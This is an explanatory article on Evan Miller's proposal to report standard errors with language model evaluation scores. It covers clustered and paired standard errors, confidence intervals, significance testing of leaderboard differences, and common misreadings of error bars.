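# Evan Miller's proposal to report standard errors with language model evaluation scores

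## How evaluation scores were reported before November 2024

A language model evaluation, or eval, is a test made of many scored questions or tasks. Companies that build language models publish the average score as a measure of what a model can do, and readers use it to compare models. The average has some error because it comes from a limited set of questions, but until late 2024 most published tables did not indicate how much. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller proposed a remedy that other sciences already used. It treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population of possible questions and reports each average with its standard error, which measures how much the average could vary by chance.

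Miller came to the subject from web experiments. He had written several articles on the statistics of A/B tests, including *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, and built online calculators for sample sizes and significance tests. In an A/B test, a website shows two versions of a page to different visitors and compares the results. Miller wrote the evals paper at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

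### From question scores to a mean

HumanEval, a popular eval, consists of 164 Python programming problems. A model writes a program for each problem, and the program receives a binary score of 1 if it passes a set of automatic checks or 0 if it fails. A model that solves 131 of the 164 problems has a mean score of 79.9%, and each further problem it solves adds about 0.6 percentage points. Other evals use continuous scores, which can also fall between 0 and 1. For example, a reading-comprehension eval may give partial credit to an answer that shares some of its words with the reference answer. In both cases, the mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of questions.

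The 79.9% score could have been different for two reasons. First, HumanEval could have contained another 164 problems of the same kind and difficulty, and the model might have solved a few more or a few fewer of them. Second, the model's score could vary on the same problems. Language models usually pick each word at random from likely candidates, so a model may solve a borderline problem on one run and fail it on the next. Miller therefore splits the score on each question into the average the model would get over many attempts at that question and a random part that averages out to zero.

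The standard deviation, which is easily confused with the standard error, measures how much scores vary from one question to the next. Suppose a model gets 80% of the questions right on an eval that scores each answer 1 or 0. The mean is 0.8, so four fifths of the scores are 0.2 above it and one fifth are 0.8 below it. The standard deviation, a kind of average of those gaps that gives extra weight to the larger ones, is 0.4. Adding more questions does not shrink it, because an eval of 10,000 such questions has the same proportion of ones and zeros as an eval of 100.

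If an eval were repeated many times with newly drawn questions, the standard error would be the standard deviation of the resulting mean scores. It can be estimated from the scores of a single eval. For the 80% model, it is 4 percentage points on a test of 100 questions and 0.4 points on a test of 10,000, because lucky and unlucky questions cancel out better in a long test. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

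### The highest number in bold

Most publications reported evaluation scores without standard errors. Researchers and companies ran evals with what Miller called a "highest number is best" mentality. They put the top score in a table in bold but did not necessarily test whether the lead could be due to chance. On HumanEval, a lead of two percentage points comes to about three problems out of 164. With a standard error of around 3 points on each model's score, a new set of problems could well reverse the order.

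Language researchers often reported scores without statistical tests before today's chatbots existed, and the practice was already being criticized. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018), in *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing*, reviewed the long papers from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference in language research. Of the 180 that reported experiments, 63 included a significance test, which checks whether a difference between two systems would be unlikely if they were equally good. Of those 63, 21 did not name the test, and another 6 used one that did not suit their data. Machine translation had a somewhat stronger tradition of testing, but the share of papers with a significance test peaked at 65.0%, in 2011, according to *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021),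 a survey of 769 papers.

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined whether tests were long enough to support the claims based on them. They collected claims of a new best result on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, identifying them partly by bold type. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. For each task, they estimated the smallest true improvement that an experiment would detect at least 80% of the time. On SST-2, which has 1,821 test items, this was about 1.0 percentage point, while the average claimed improvement was just under 0.6. They estimated that only about half of the claimed improvements would have passed a significance test. This estimate is rough because they did not have item-by-item results for every paper and used a regression instead.

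Although models had changed a great deal by 2024, papers still reported their scores in the same way. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, a study led from Meta, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) observed that papers "rarely report more than a single number per benchmark" (a benchmark is a published eval that many groups share). They trained ten models that differed only in their random starting values, saved each one at 21 points during training, and computed a 95% confidence interval for every score (a range from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples). The interval extended on average 8.3 points to either side of the score on COPA, which has 100 questions, 2.0 points on PIQA, which has 1,838, and 0.9 points on HellaSwag, which has 10,042. The final models scored between 70% and 79% on all three, so most of the difference in interval width comes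 from the number of questions.

### The exceptions

Miller did not claim that nobody reported uncertainty. His first exception is Chatbot Arena, a website where a user types in any question, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, had gathered about 240,000 votes by January 2024. They turned the votes into one score per model by means of the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores fixes the probability that one model beats the other. (Miller calls these Elo scores, after the chess rating. The site had used Elo earlier and dropped it, because Bradley–Terry scores are better suited to statistical estimation.)

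Chiang and colleagues tried two methods for computing the intervals. The bootstrap redraws many samples, with replacement, from the data and records how much the result varies. The "sandwich" standard error is a formula that still works in large samples when the Bradley–Terry model does not quite fit the votes. In a simulation, they found that the sandwich intervals were narrower in large samples, and they put those on the site. They also used the intervals to compute an approximate ranking that allows for uncertainty. A model ranks one place lower for each rival whose whole interval lies above its own, so two models with overlapping intervals can share first place.

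Miller found error bars "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer evals, even though some of the software for running such evals already computed them. OpenAI's evals code estimated the standard error by the bootstrap. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, had a built-in metric called stderr(). UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, part of the current documentation, defines it as the standard error of the mean and offers a bootstrap version as well. According to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, most of the ready-made scorers report both accuracy and stderr by default, so anyone who uses those defaults can report the standard error without further calculation.

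The exception closest to Miller's own proposal is Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, from July 2024. Meta's Llama Team, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reasoned that a benchmark score is an estimate of a model's true performance, and that the estimate has variance because the questions are a finite sample from some underlying distribution. The team took its method from Madaan and colleagues and gave 95% confidence intervals that extend to either side of the score by

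$$CI(S) = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{S \times (1-S)}{N}}$$

where S is the score as a fraction and N is the number of questions. For a score of 80% on 164 questions this gives 6.1 percentage points each way.

The team acknowledged that the formula incorrectly assumes scores follow a normal distribution, since a score cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100%. Preliminary bootstrap experiments suggested that the intervals were nevertheless a good approximation for discrete metrics, such as right-or-wrong marks. The team left out the interval wherever a score was not a simple average over N questions, such as a mean of subject-by-subject means, because the formula does not apply to those scores. The report's table of multilingual results, whose figures are averages over several languages, has no intervals. The team described the width of the intervals it did give as a lower bound on the real variation,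 because scores can also vary for reasons other than the choice of questions.

The Llama 3 report's results for programming languages other than Python include 95% confidence intervals. On HumanEval problems in C++, the largest model scored 82.0 ± 5.9 and the middle one 71.4 ± 7.0. On MBPP, another set of short programming problems, the same two models scored 67.5 ± 4.6 and 65.2 ± 4.7 in C++. Readers can see from the intervals that the 2.3-point lead on MBPP is small compared with the uncertainty in either score. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, the error bars that AI companies publish in 2026 are mostly standard errors, which are about half as wide. The Llama 3 report's main results table still had the best model in each size class in bold. Miller welcomed the report's intervals as a "notable exception" but argued that some were too wide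 and others too narrow.

### How rare the exceptions were

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, November 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new language model benchmark, or substantially changed an old one, and reported how models did on it. They came from a pool of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language research between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts coded the 445 papers using a fixed list of questions. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare their results.

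Bean and colleagues reviewed conference papers, which are not where most people see evaluation scores. They acknowledge that their review misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It also excludes the reports in which companies announce new models, such as Meta's on Llama 3. Coding the papers also required judgement. Most papers had one main reviewer, and where two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Still, correcting a few miscoded papers would not raise the 16% figure to a majority.

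The 16.0% figure is also imprecise because "uncertainty estimates" can mean several things. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, as a fairly good example, and credit its creators with comparing models over multiple runs and reporting standard deviations. A standard deviation over runs measures how much the score varies when the questions stay the same. It doesn't include the random variation from the choice of questions, which Miller's standard error does.

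The reviewers also recorded how each benchmark's creators chose its questions, which matters because Miller's proposal treats the questions as a random sample. Random sampling played some part in 17.1% of the 445 benchmarks and was the only method in 7.0%, or about 31. Creators far more often picked questions to cover a particular task (55.2%, at least in part) or filtered a larger collection by set rules (46.2%). They relied entirely on easily available datasets for 12.3% of the benchmarks and partly on them for another 27.0%.

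## The November 2024 proposal and its formulas

Miller proposes to analyse an eval as if its questions "were drawn at random from a (hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population of questions", although few benchmark creators choose their questions at random. For HumanEval, the super-population would be all the short Python problems that could have appeared in place of its 164.

This assumption lets a researcher study the skill behind a score. People want to know how well a model writes short programs in general, and its results on the 164 problems in HumanEval are evidence of that. Pollsters similarly use a thousand voters to draw conclusions about a whole electorate, although they can say who belongs to the electorate, while nobody can list the questions in a super-population. NIST, the US standards agency, has pointed out that Miller's error bars are too wide for a reader who cares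 only about the particular questions in a benchmark.

The choice of questions also determines which skill an eval's score can measure. If an eval includes only hard problems, its average estimates performance on hard problems, however many there are. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), a guide from the job-search company Indeed, makes the same assumption of random inputs. It adds that any filtering should only be used to match the sample to the population of interest.

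### The true mean

In symbols, Miller's split of the score on question i into a long-run average and a random remainder is

$$s_i = x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

If a model solves a programming problem on 70% of attempts, x_i is 0.7, and ε_i is +0.3 when the model succeeds and −0.7 when it fails. The mean of ε_i is zero because 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.7) = 0.

The true mean, μ, is the average of x_i over the whole super-population. It is also the average of s_i, because the remainders average to zero. A researcher cannot observe μ and has only n scores and their mean, s̄.

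According to the law of large numbers, the mean of independent draws approaches μ as the number of draws grows. This justifies using s̄ as an estimate of μ, but it doesn't show how large the error is likely to be with 164 questions. The central limit theorem (CLT) describes the shape of the error. Over repeated samples, the mean of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve centred on μ, even if each score can only be 0 or 1.

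The width of that bell curve is the standard error. Miller presents his formula for it as a consequence of the CLT, though the formula requires only independent draws and a finite variance. The bell shape matters when a researcher uses the standard error to compute a 95% confidence interval.

### Deriving the standard error

The variance of the scores is their average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. The derivation uses two facts about variances. Variances of independent quantities add up, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². The mean is the sum of n independent scores divided by n, so

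$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_1)+\dots+\mathrm{Var}(s_n)}{n^2} = \frac{n\,\mathrm{Var}(s)}{n^2} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{n}$$

The standard error is the square root of this. Since Var(s) belongs to the unseen super-population, the researcher has to estimate it from the scores, which gives Miller's general formula:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\times\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}$$

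Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects a small bias. Scores lie closer on the whole to their own mean than to μ, so dividing the sum of their squared distances from that mean by n would underestimate the variance slightly on average.

Because n stands under a square root, four times as many questions halve the standard error.

### Binary scores

If every score is 0 or 1, the formula becomes much simpler. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the average of the squared scores equals s̄. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, or s̄ − s̄², which is s̄(1 − s̄). The standard error is then

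$$SE_{\text{binary}} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

If five questions have the scores 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.6. Three scores are 0.4 above it and two are 0.6 below it, so the squared distances add up to 1.2. The general formula divides 1.2 by 4 and then by 5 and takes the square root, which gives a standard error of 0.245. The binary formula gives the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 5, which is 0.219.

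The two answers differ because the binary formula divides by n, while the general formula divides by n − 1. This makes the general result larger by a factor of √(n/(n − 1)), an increase of 12% with five questions and 0.3% with HumanEval's 164. For a model that solves 131 of the HumanEval problems, the standard error is 3.14 percentage points by the general formula and 3.13 by the binary formula.

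The binary formula needs only the mean and the number of questions, so anyone can calculate a standard error for an accuracy published without one, as long as the questions are independent and the model answered each once.

### Partial credit and the Llama 3 intervals

If the five scores are instead 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 and 0, the mean is still 0.6, but most of the scores are closer to it. The squared distances add up to 0.58, and the general formula gives a standard error of 0.170. The binary formula uses only the mean and the number of questions, which haven't changed, so it gives 0.219 again, 29% too large.

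The binary formula errs in this direction for any scores between 0 and 1, apart from the small n − 1 correction. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so s² ≤ s for every score. The average of s² is therefore at most μ, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathbb{E}[s^2]-\mu^2 \le \mu-\mu^2 = \mu(1-\mu)$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over the super-population. The two sides are equal only if every score is exactly 0 or 1. If scores spread evenly over the whole range, the true variance is 1/12 and the binary formula puts it at 1/4. The standard error is then too large by a factor of √3, or 1.73.

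This is the basis of Miller's correction to Meta's Llama 3 report. He observed that Meta used the binary formula for all its intervals, including those for F1 scores. An F1 score gives partial credit by combining the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced. If the reference answer has two words and the model's four-word answer includes both, the F1 score is 0.67.

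Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the information page for one of the models, lists F1 as the metric for two reading-comprehension evals, QuAC and DROP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the largest model scored 53.6 ± 1.1 on QuAC and 84.8 ± 0.7 on DROP. Meta's formula gives the same ± 0.7 for a score of 0.848 on DROP's 9,622 questions. However, the Llama team had endorsed the formula only for discrete metrics, and F1 is not discrete because it allows partial credit. The intervals are therefore too wide, by an amount that depends on how many answers earned partial credit, which can't be determined from the averages.

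### The conditions

According to Miller, the central limit theorem applies to any eval with a large number of independently drawn questions and scores that have finite variance.

The requirement of finite variance is rarely a problem. Scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most μ(1 − μ), which is never more than 1/4, so the standard error on n independent questions cannot be much above 0.5/√n. That is 3.9 percentage points for 164 questions and 0.7 for 5,000. An eval with an unlimited score, such as money earned in a simulated business, has no such limit, and a few very large results could dominate the average.

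Miller does not give a minimum size for "large". In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova accept the method for benchmarks with thousands of examples but not for small ones.

Independence fails more often than either of the other conditions, because many evals contain clusters of related questions. DROP, QuAC, SQuAD and RACE ask several questions about each passage. MGSM contains 250 grade-school math problems, each in ten languages. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, and a model that cannot solve a problem in German will probably fail in French too. The simple formula treats these related failures as independent.

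Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which comes from the social sciences. It adds a term for every pair of questions in the same cluster:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2+\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i\,d_j}$$

Here d_i is the score on question i minus the mean, and each pair of questions from the same cluster counts once. If the scores on two related questions are both above the mean, or both below it, their product is positive and the standard error grows. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products tend to cancel and the simple formula is correct. If a model always gave equally good answers to all ten versions of an MGSM problem, the eval would contain only 250 independent observations, and its standard error would be √10, or about 3.2, times the simple one.

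Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three evals. The last column below is the number of questions in each eval divided by the square of his ratio, which gives the number of independent questions that would provide the same precision.

| Eval | Questions | Clusters | Simple SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
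| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

RACE-H, the high-school part of RACE, has the fewest questions per cluster, and accounting for clustering increases its standard error only slightly. On DROP, the simple formula makes the score look three times as precise as it is. The ratio of the clustered standard error to the simple one depends on the model as well as the eval, because it reflects how similar a model's scores are within each cluster.

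Clustering is also why Miller thought that some of Meta's intervals were too narrow. For DROP, ignoring partial credit makes the interval too wide, while ignoring clustering makes it too narrow. Clustering probably has the larger effect. If the ratio of 3.05 also applied to Llama 3, the ± 0.7 would become about ± 2.2 before the correction for partial credit, which would reduce it. The binary formula would have to overstate the standard error by a factor of about three to cancel the effect of clustering, well above the factor of 1.73 for evenly spread scores.

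The stderr() metric in UK AISI's Inspect framework can compute clustered standard errors, but only if the user specifies which label defines the clusters. By default, it uses the simple formula.

### Several answers to one question

A researcher may have a model answer each question several times to reduce the effect of luck. The answers to one question form a cluster too, since they share its difficulty. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and gives the same answers on each of ten runs, the nine extra runs add no information, and the standard error is still 4 percentage points. A researcher who treats the 1,000 answers as independent would calculate 1.3 percentage points.

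Miller instead averages the scores of the K answers to each question and applies the general formula to the n averages. The binary formula no longer works, even for right-or-wrong questions, because a question the model answers correctly on seven of ten runs now scores 0.7. According to UK AISI, Inspect also averages the scores of repeated answers by default before computing the standard error.

Averaging does reduce the standard error if the model's answers vary. The variance of the mean has one part from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the answers, and only the second shrinks with K:

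$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n}$$

where σ_i² is the variance of ε_i, the random part of the score on question i. In Miller's example, the scores are binary and the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Then Var(x) is 1/12 and the average σ_i² is 1/6. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the luck in the choice of questions remains. With a single answer per question, the formula already includes both kinds of luck, so a researcher does not need repeated runs to report a valid standard error.

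### Why Miller does without the bootstrap

For a plain average, the bootstrap in OpenAI's evals code is a slow way to get nearly the same number as the formula. As the number of resamples grows, the standard deviation of their means approaches the general formula with n in place of n − 1, which gives 0.219 for the scores 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. With 1,000 resamples, the default in Inspect, the result typically varies by about 2% from one run to the next.

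Miller therefore regards the bootstrap as unnecessary "unless a complicated sampling scheme or estimator is being used". A median score would be one such estimator, since the formula for the mean does not apply to it. Indeed recommends a cluster bootstrap for data with several model runs per input, which redraws each input together with all its runs. For a plain mean with the same number of runs on every input, averaging each input's runs first is enough. An ordinary bootstrap that redraws questions one at a time does not account for clustering, because it assumes that questions are independent, as the simple formula does.

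### The reporting format

Miller suggests adding the number of questions in each eval to the usual table of results and putting the standard error in parentheses beneath each mean, as is common in other sciences. He illustrates the format with two invented models.

| | MATH | HumanEval | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 5,000 | 164 | 2,500 |
| "Galleon" | 65.5% | 83.6% | 75.3% |
| | (0.7%) | (3.2%) | (0.9%) |
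| "Dreadnought" | 63.0% | 86.7% | 78.0% |
| | (0.7%) | (3.0%) | (0.9%) |

Reporting the number of questions lets readers check a standard error themselves. The MATH figures agree with the binary formula. The HumanEval figures are slightly higher than the 2.9 and 2.7 that the formula gives, but Miller labels all the numbers as fictional.

The parentheses also avoid the ambiguity of the ± sign. Meta used it for half the width of a 95% confidence interval, and Google DeepMind has used it for a standard error, according to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*.

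For evals with related questions, Miller adds the number of clusters to the table and reports clustered standard errors. The two models' MGSM scores stay at 75.3% and 78.0%, but their standard errors rise from 0.9% to 1.6% and 1.5%, respectively.

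## What a confidence interval says, and when a difference is significant

A reader can turn any standard error in Miller's suggested table into a 95% confidence interval:

$$CI_{95\%} = \bar{s} \pm 1.96 \times SE$$

The hypothetical model Galleon scores 65.5% on the 5,000 questions of MATH. The binary formula gives a standard error of 0.67 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 64.2% to 66.8%.

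The number 1.96 comes from the bell curve that the mean score follows over repeated samples. A bell curve has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the mean score falls within 1.96 standard errors of μ in 95% of samples. In those samples, an interval extending 1.96 standard errors either side of the score contains μ.

The 95% is a property of the method, and any particular interval, such as 64.2% to 66.8%, either contains μ or doesn't. To state a 95% probability that μ lies in this range, a researcher would need Bayesian statistics, which starts from an assumption about which values were plausible before the test. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, calls the distinction pedantic and largely irrelevant to practical decisions. He points out that the two approaches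 typically produce the same numbers with large datasets.

The mean score on a new set of 5,000 questions would fall inside the first interval only about 83% of the time, because the new set would have its own sampling error. Expecting 95% of repeat evals to score inside the interval is a worse mistake.

### The standard error of a difference

Galleon's confidence interval shows how precise its score is. To decide whether Galleon is better than Dreadnought, the other invented model, a researcher needs the standard error of the difference between the two scores. Whether the difference is large enough to matter is a separate question that depends on how someone wants to use the models.

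If the errors in two scores are independent, their variances add up, even though the researcher is subtracting one score from the other. This gives

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} \qquad\qquad z = \frac{\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B}{SE_{A-B}}$$

The z-score is the difference measured in standard errors. A researcher can convert it to a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two models were equally good. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if p is below 0.05, which means a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96.

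These formulas need only the published scores and standard errors, and they work even if two companies tested their models on different random subsets of the questions. If both models answered the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and taking the standard error of those differences. Hard questions tend to lower both scores, so subtracting removes part of the random variation that comes from the choice of questions.

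### Galleon and Dreadnought

Miller imagines someone choosing between the two models for work that involves programming and mathematics. Dreadnought leads on two of the three evals by slightly more than it trails on the third. The table below shows the comparison recalculated from the scores and the number of questions, except for the last row, which uses Miller's clustered standard errors.

| Eval | Galleon minus Dreadnought | SE of each score | SE of difference | z | p |
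|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +2.5 | 0.67 and 0.68 | 0.96 | 2.6 | 0.009 |
| HumanEval | −3.1 | 2.9 and 2.7 | 3.9 | −0.8 | 0.43 |
| MGSM, if questions are independent | −2.7 | 0.86 and 0.83 | 1.20 | −2.3 | 0.02 |
| MGSM, clustered | −2.7 | 1.6 and 1.5 | 2.2 | −1.2 | 0.22 |

On MATH, Dreadnought's 95% interval runs from 61.7% to 64.3% and slightly overlaps Galleon's, which starts at 64.2%. The difference between the two scores is still significant, because its own interval runs from 0.6 to 4.4 points and excludes zero. For the two true means to be equal, Galleon's score would have to be much too high and Dreadnought's much too low, which is less likely than one large error alone.

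Dreadnought's lead on HumanEval is larger than Galleon's on MATH, but it amounts to about five problems out of 164, well within the range of chance. On MGSM, whether the difference is significant depends on whether the analysis accounts for clustering. The 2,500 questions come from only 250 problems, and a researcher who treated the questions as independent would declare Dreadnought significantly better.

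Miller's opening table misprints Dreadnought's HumanEval score as 87.7%. The difference listed beside it, −3.1, fits a score of 86.7%. The standard errors he invented for HumanEval are slightly larger and give a z-score of −0.7, which leads to the same conclusion.

Miller compares the models question by question and gives 95% intervals for the difference of +1.2 to +3.8 on MATH, −7.2 to +1.0 on HumanEval and −6.1 to +0.7 on MGSM. Only the MATH difference is significant. He concludes that a careful analyst would tend to reject the first impression that Dreadnought is the better model and lean towards the opposite view. The case for the opposite view is weaker than the case for rejecting the first impression, because the HumanEval and MGSM intervals include Dreadnought leads of up to about six or seven points.

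A difference that is not significant may still be real. This matters most when a company cites a lack of significance to reassure readers about safety. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with earlier models on how well they avoid producing forbidden content, and reported that for most categories the "regressions are not statistically significant". A reader needs the number of test prompts, or an interval for each difference, to know whether the tests could have detected a worrying decline.

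### How readers misread error bars

Many people judge a chart by whether the error bars overlap. How well this works depends on what the bars represent. The table below assumes two models with equal standard errors and independent errors.

| Gap between the scores | What the chart looks like | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 SE | Bars of ±1 SE just touch | 1.41 | 0.16 |
| 2.77 SE | Bars of ±1 SE are apart, 95% bars overlap | 1.96 | 0.05 |
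| 3.92 SE | 95% bars just touch | 2.77 | 0.006 |

When error bars show one standard error, a visible gap between two models' bars can easily be due to chance, and treating it as significant leads to false claims of progress. When they show 95% confidence intervals, the bars can overlap by a fair amount even though the models differ significantly, so treating any overlap as a lack of significance leads people to overlook real differences.

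Arawjo argues that AI developers should therefore draw 95% intervals and always label them. A bar of plus or minus one standard error has only about a 68% chance of capturing the true value, yet viewers treat it as close to certain. In his example chart, GPT-5.5 appears to be the clear winner because its bar doesn't overlap the others. When he doubles the bars to approximate 95% intervals, they overlap. This does not prove that the lead is due to chance, as the MATH example shows, and Arawjo acknowledges that 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when a difference is significant. He considers the caution of using wider intervals reasonable because benchmarks are imperfect measures of ability.

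He would also like to replace the hard ends of the bars. Citing 2014 experiments by Michael Correll and Michael Gleicher, he argues that viewers treat values just inside a bar as possible and values just outside it as impossible. He proposes a solid band for the 95% interval that fades out towards the limits of the 99% and 99.9% intervals.

Arawjo found that AI companies were publishing more error bars in 2026, but that many had no clear label. Scale AI, which runs leaderboards, gave a ± figure without defining it, and called it only a "range" on its full leaderboard.

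He also quotes a caption that leaves unclear what the error bars represent. It appears twice in Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026), under charts of results on 76 problems that human experts had solved and 23 that they had not. Each model attempted every problem five times. The caption reads "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" and gives no confidence level. Taken literally, it means that Anthropic resampled the five attempts at each problem but kept the problems fixed. The bars would then leave out the variation due to the choice of problems, which is probably the larger part of the uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.4% on the 76 problems and tended to solve a problem either almost every time or never, so its standard error over new problems would be close to the binary formula's 4.8 points, even with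 five attempts at each.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs many models on the same benchmarks, describes the error bars on its main chart as a "confidence interval of plus and minus one standard error". This is a valid 68% interval, but a reader who assumes the usual 95% will think the scores are about twice as precise as they are.

The only report Arawjo had seen with 95% intervals as error bars was METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time it takes a human expert, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. METR (2026) puts this at about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because METR computes it by the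 bootstrap, from a curve fitted to the results, and had few tasks long enough to test the model's limits. One of the researchers behind the measurements wrote in METR (2026) that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, since models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but he still saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

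### How much question-by-question comparison helps

The gain from comparing models on the same questions depends on how closely their scores agree. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions, Miller's formula is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A\, SE_B}$$

If the scores are uncorrelated, this formula reduces to the one for separate scores. If their correlation is 0.5 and their standard errors are equal, the standard error of the difference is the same as that of either score.

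Real models come close to this second case. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), Sida Wang, a researcher at Meta, compared pairs of models on many evals, using millions of results on individual questions. Wang found that when two models have similar ability, the standard error of the difference between their scores is usually about the same as that of one model's score. A reader can therefore estimate the standard error of the difference from a published accuracy and the number of questions. On MATH, this rule lowers the lead needed for significance from about 1.9 points to 1.3.

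Wang explains the pattern with a simple model in which two language models have the same chance u of answering a given question correctly. The difference between their two answers then has a variance of 2u(1 − u). Most questions are either easy or hard for models of a given ability, so Wang assumes that u follows a U-shaped distribution, with many values near 0 and 1 and few in between. For Wang's distribution, the average of 2u(1 − u) is p(1 − p), where p is the models' overall accuracy. This is also the variance of a single model's binary scores.

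Averaging many answers to each question reduces the standard error further. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval for models that solve about half of the problems:

| Analysis | SE of the difference | Lead needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, one answer per question | 6 points | 12 points |
| Separate scores, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Question by question, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
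| Question by question, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The figures are rounded, and the first threshold is 10.8 points before rounding. The lead needed for significance falls from about 18 problems to between three and seven.

Averaging helps so much because the same questions tend to be hard for similar models. Once the analysis removes that shared difficulty, most of the remaining variation comes from chance in individual answers, which averaging over more answers reduces. In a comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, Wang obtained a z-score of 1.7 with one answer per problem. Averaging over five successive saved versions of each model raised it to 3.5. Wang's data come only from evals that mark answers right or wrong, and the analysis does not adjust for clusters. The pattern also does not hold on multiple-choice evals when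 models do little better than guessing.

### Leaderboards and many comparisons

A 5% threshold produces, on average, one false alarm in every 20 comparisons of equally good models. A leaderboard of nine models contains 36 pairs, so a researcher who tests every pair should expect nearly two false alarms if the models are all equally good.

In *evalci*, a paper about a software library for comparing evals, Chandrahas (2026) applied a correction for this to a table from Meta's Llama 3 report. The table gives the accuracy of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice eval with 14,042 questions. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant: GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead of 1.3 points over Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B's lead of 1.0 over Nemotron-4 340B, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 over GPT-4o.

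Without the correction, each of the three leads would be significant, with z-scores of 2.4, 2.2 and 2.2 by the formula for separate scores. Chandrahas used Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of the 36 p-values by 36, the next smallest by 35 and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is below the one before it to match. After the correction, all three leads have an adjusted p-value of 0.065, just above the threshold, so none is significant.

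Chandrahas did not have the models' answers to individual questions, so he had to treat the nine scores as if they came from separate tests. He therefore describes three as an upper limit on the number of gaps that fail the test. If the scores had a correlation of about 0.5, as Wang's measurements suggest, the z-scores for those three gaps would rise to between 3.1 and 3.4, and all eight gaps would pass even after the correction. The reanalysis is better evidence that published averages are not enough to rank close models than that a third of the ranking is due to chance.

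### Significant differences that may not matter

With enough data, a researcher can detect a difference of any size. Wang gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model has a 60% chance of answering correctly each time and another has 61%. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, which is too large to tell the models apart. With enough answers to each question, the one-point lead becomes significant. But a user who asks either model each question many times and takes the majority answer will get nearly every question right, so the lead has no practical value to that user.

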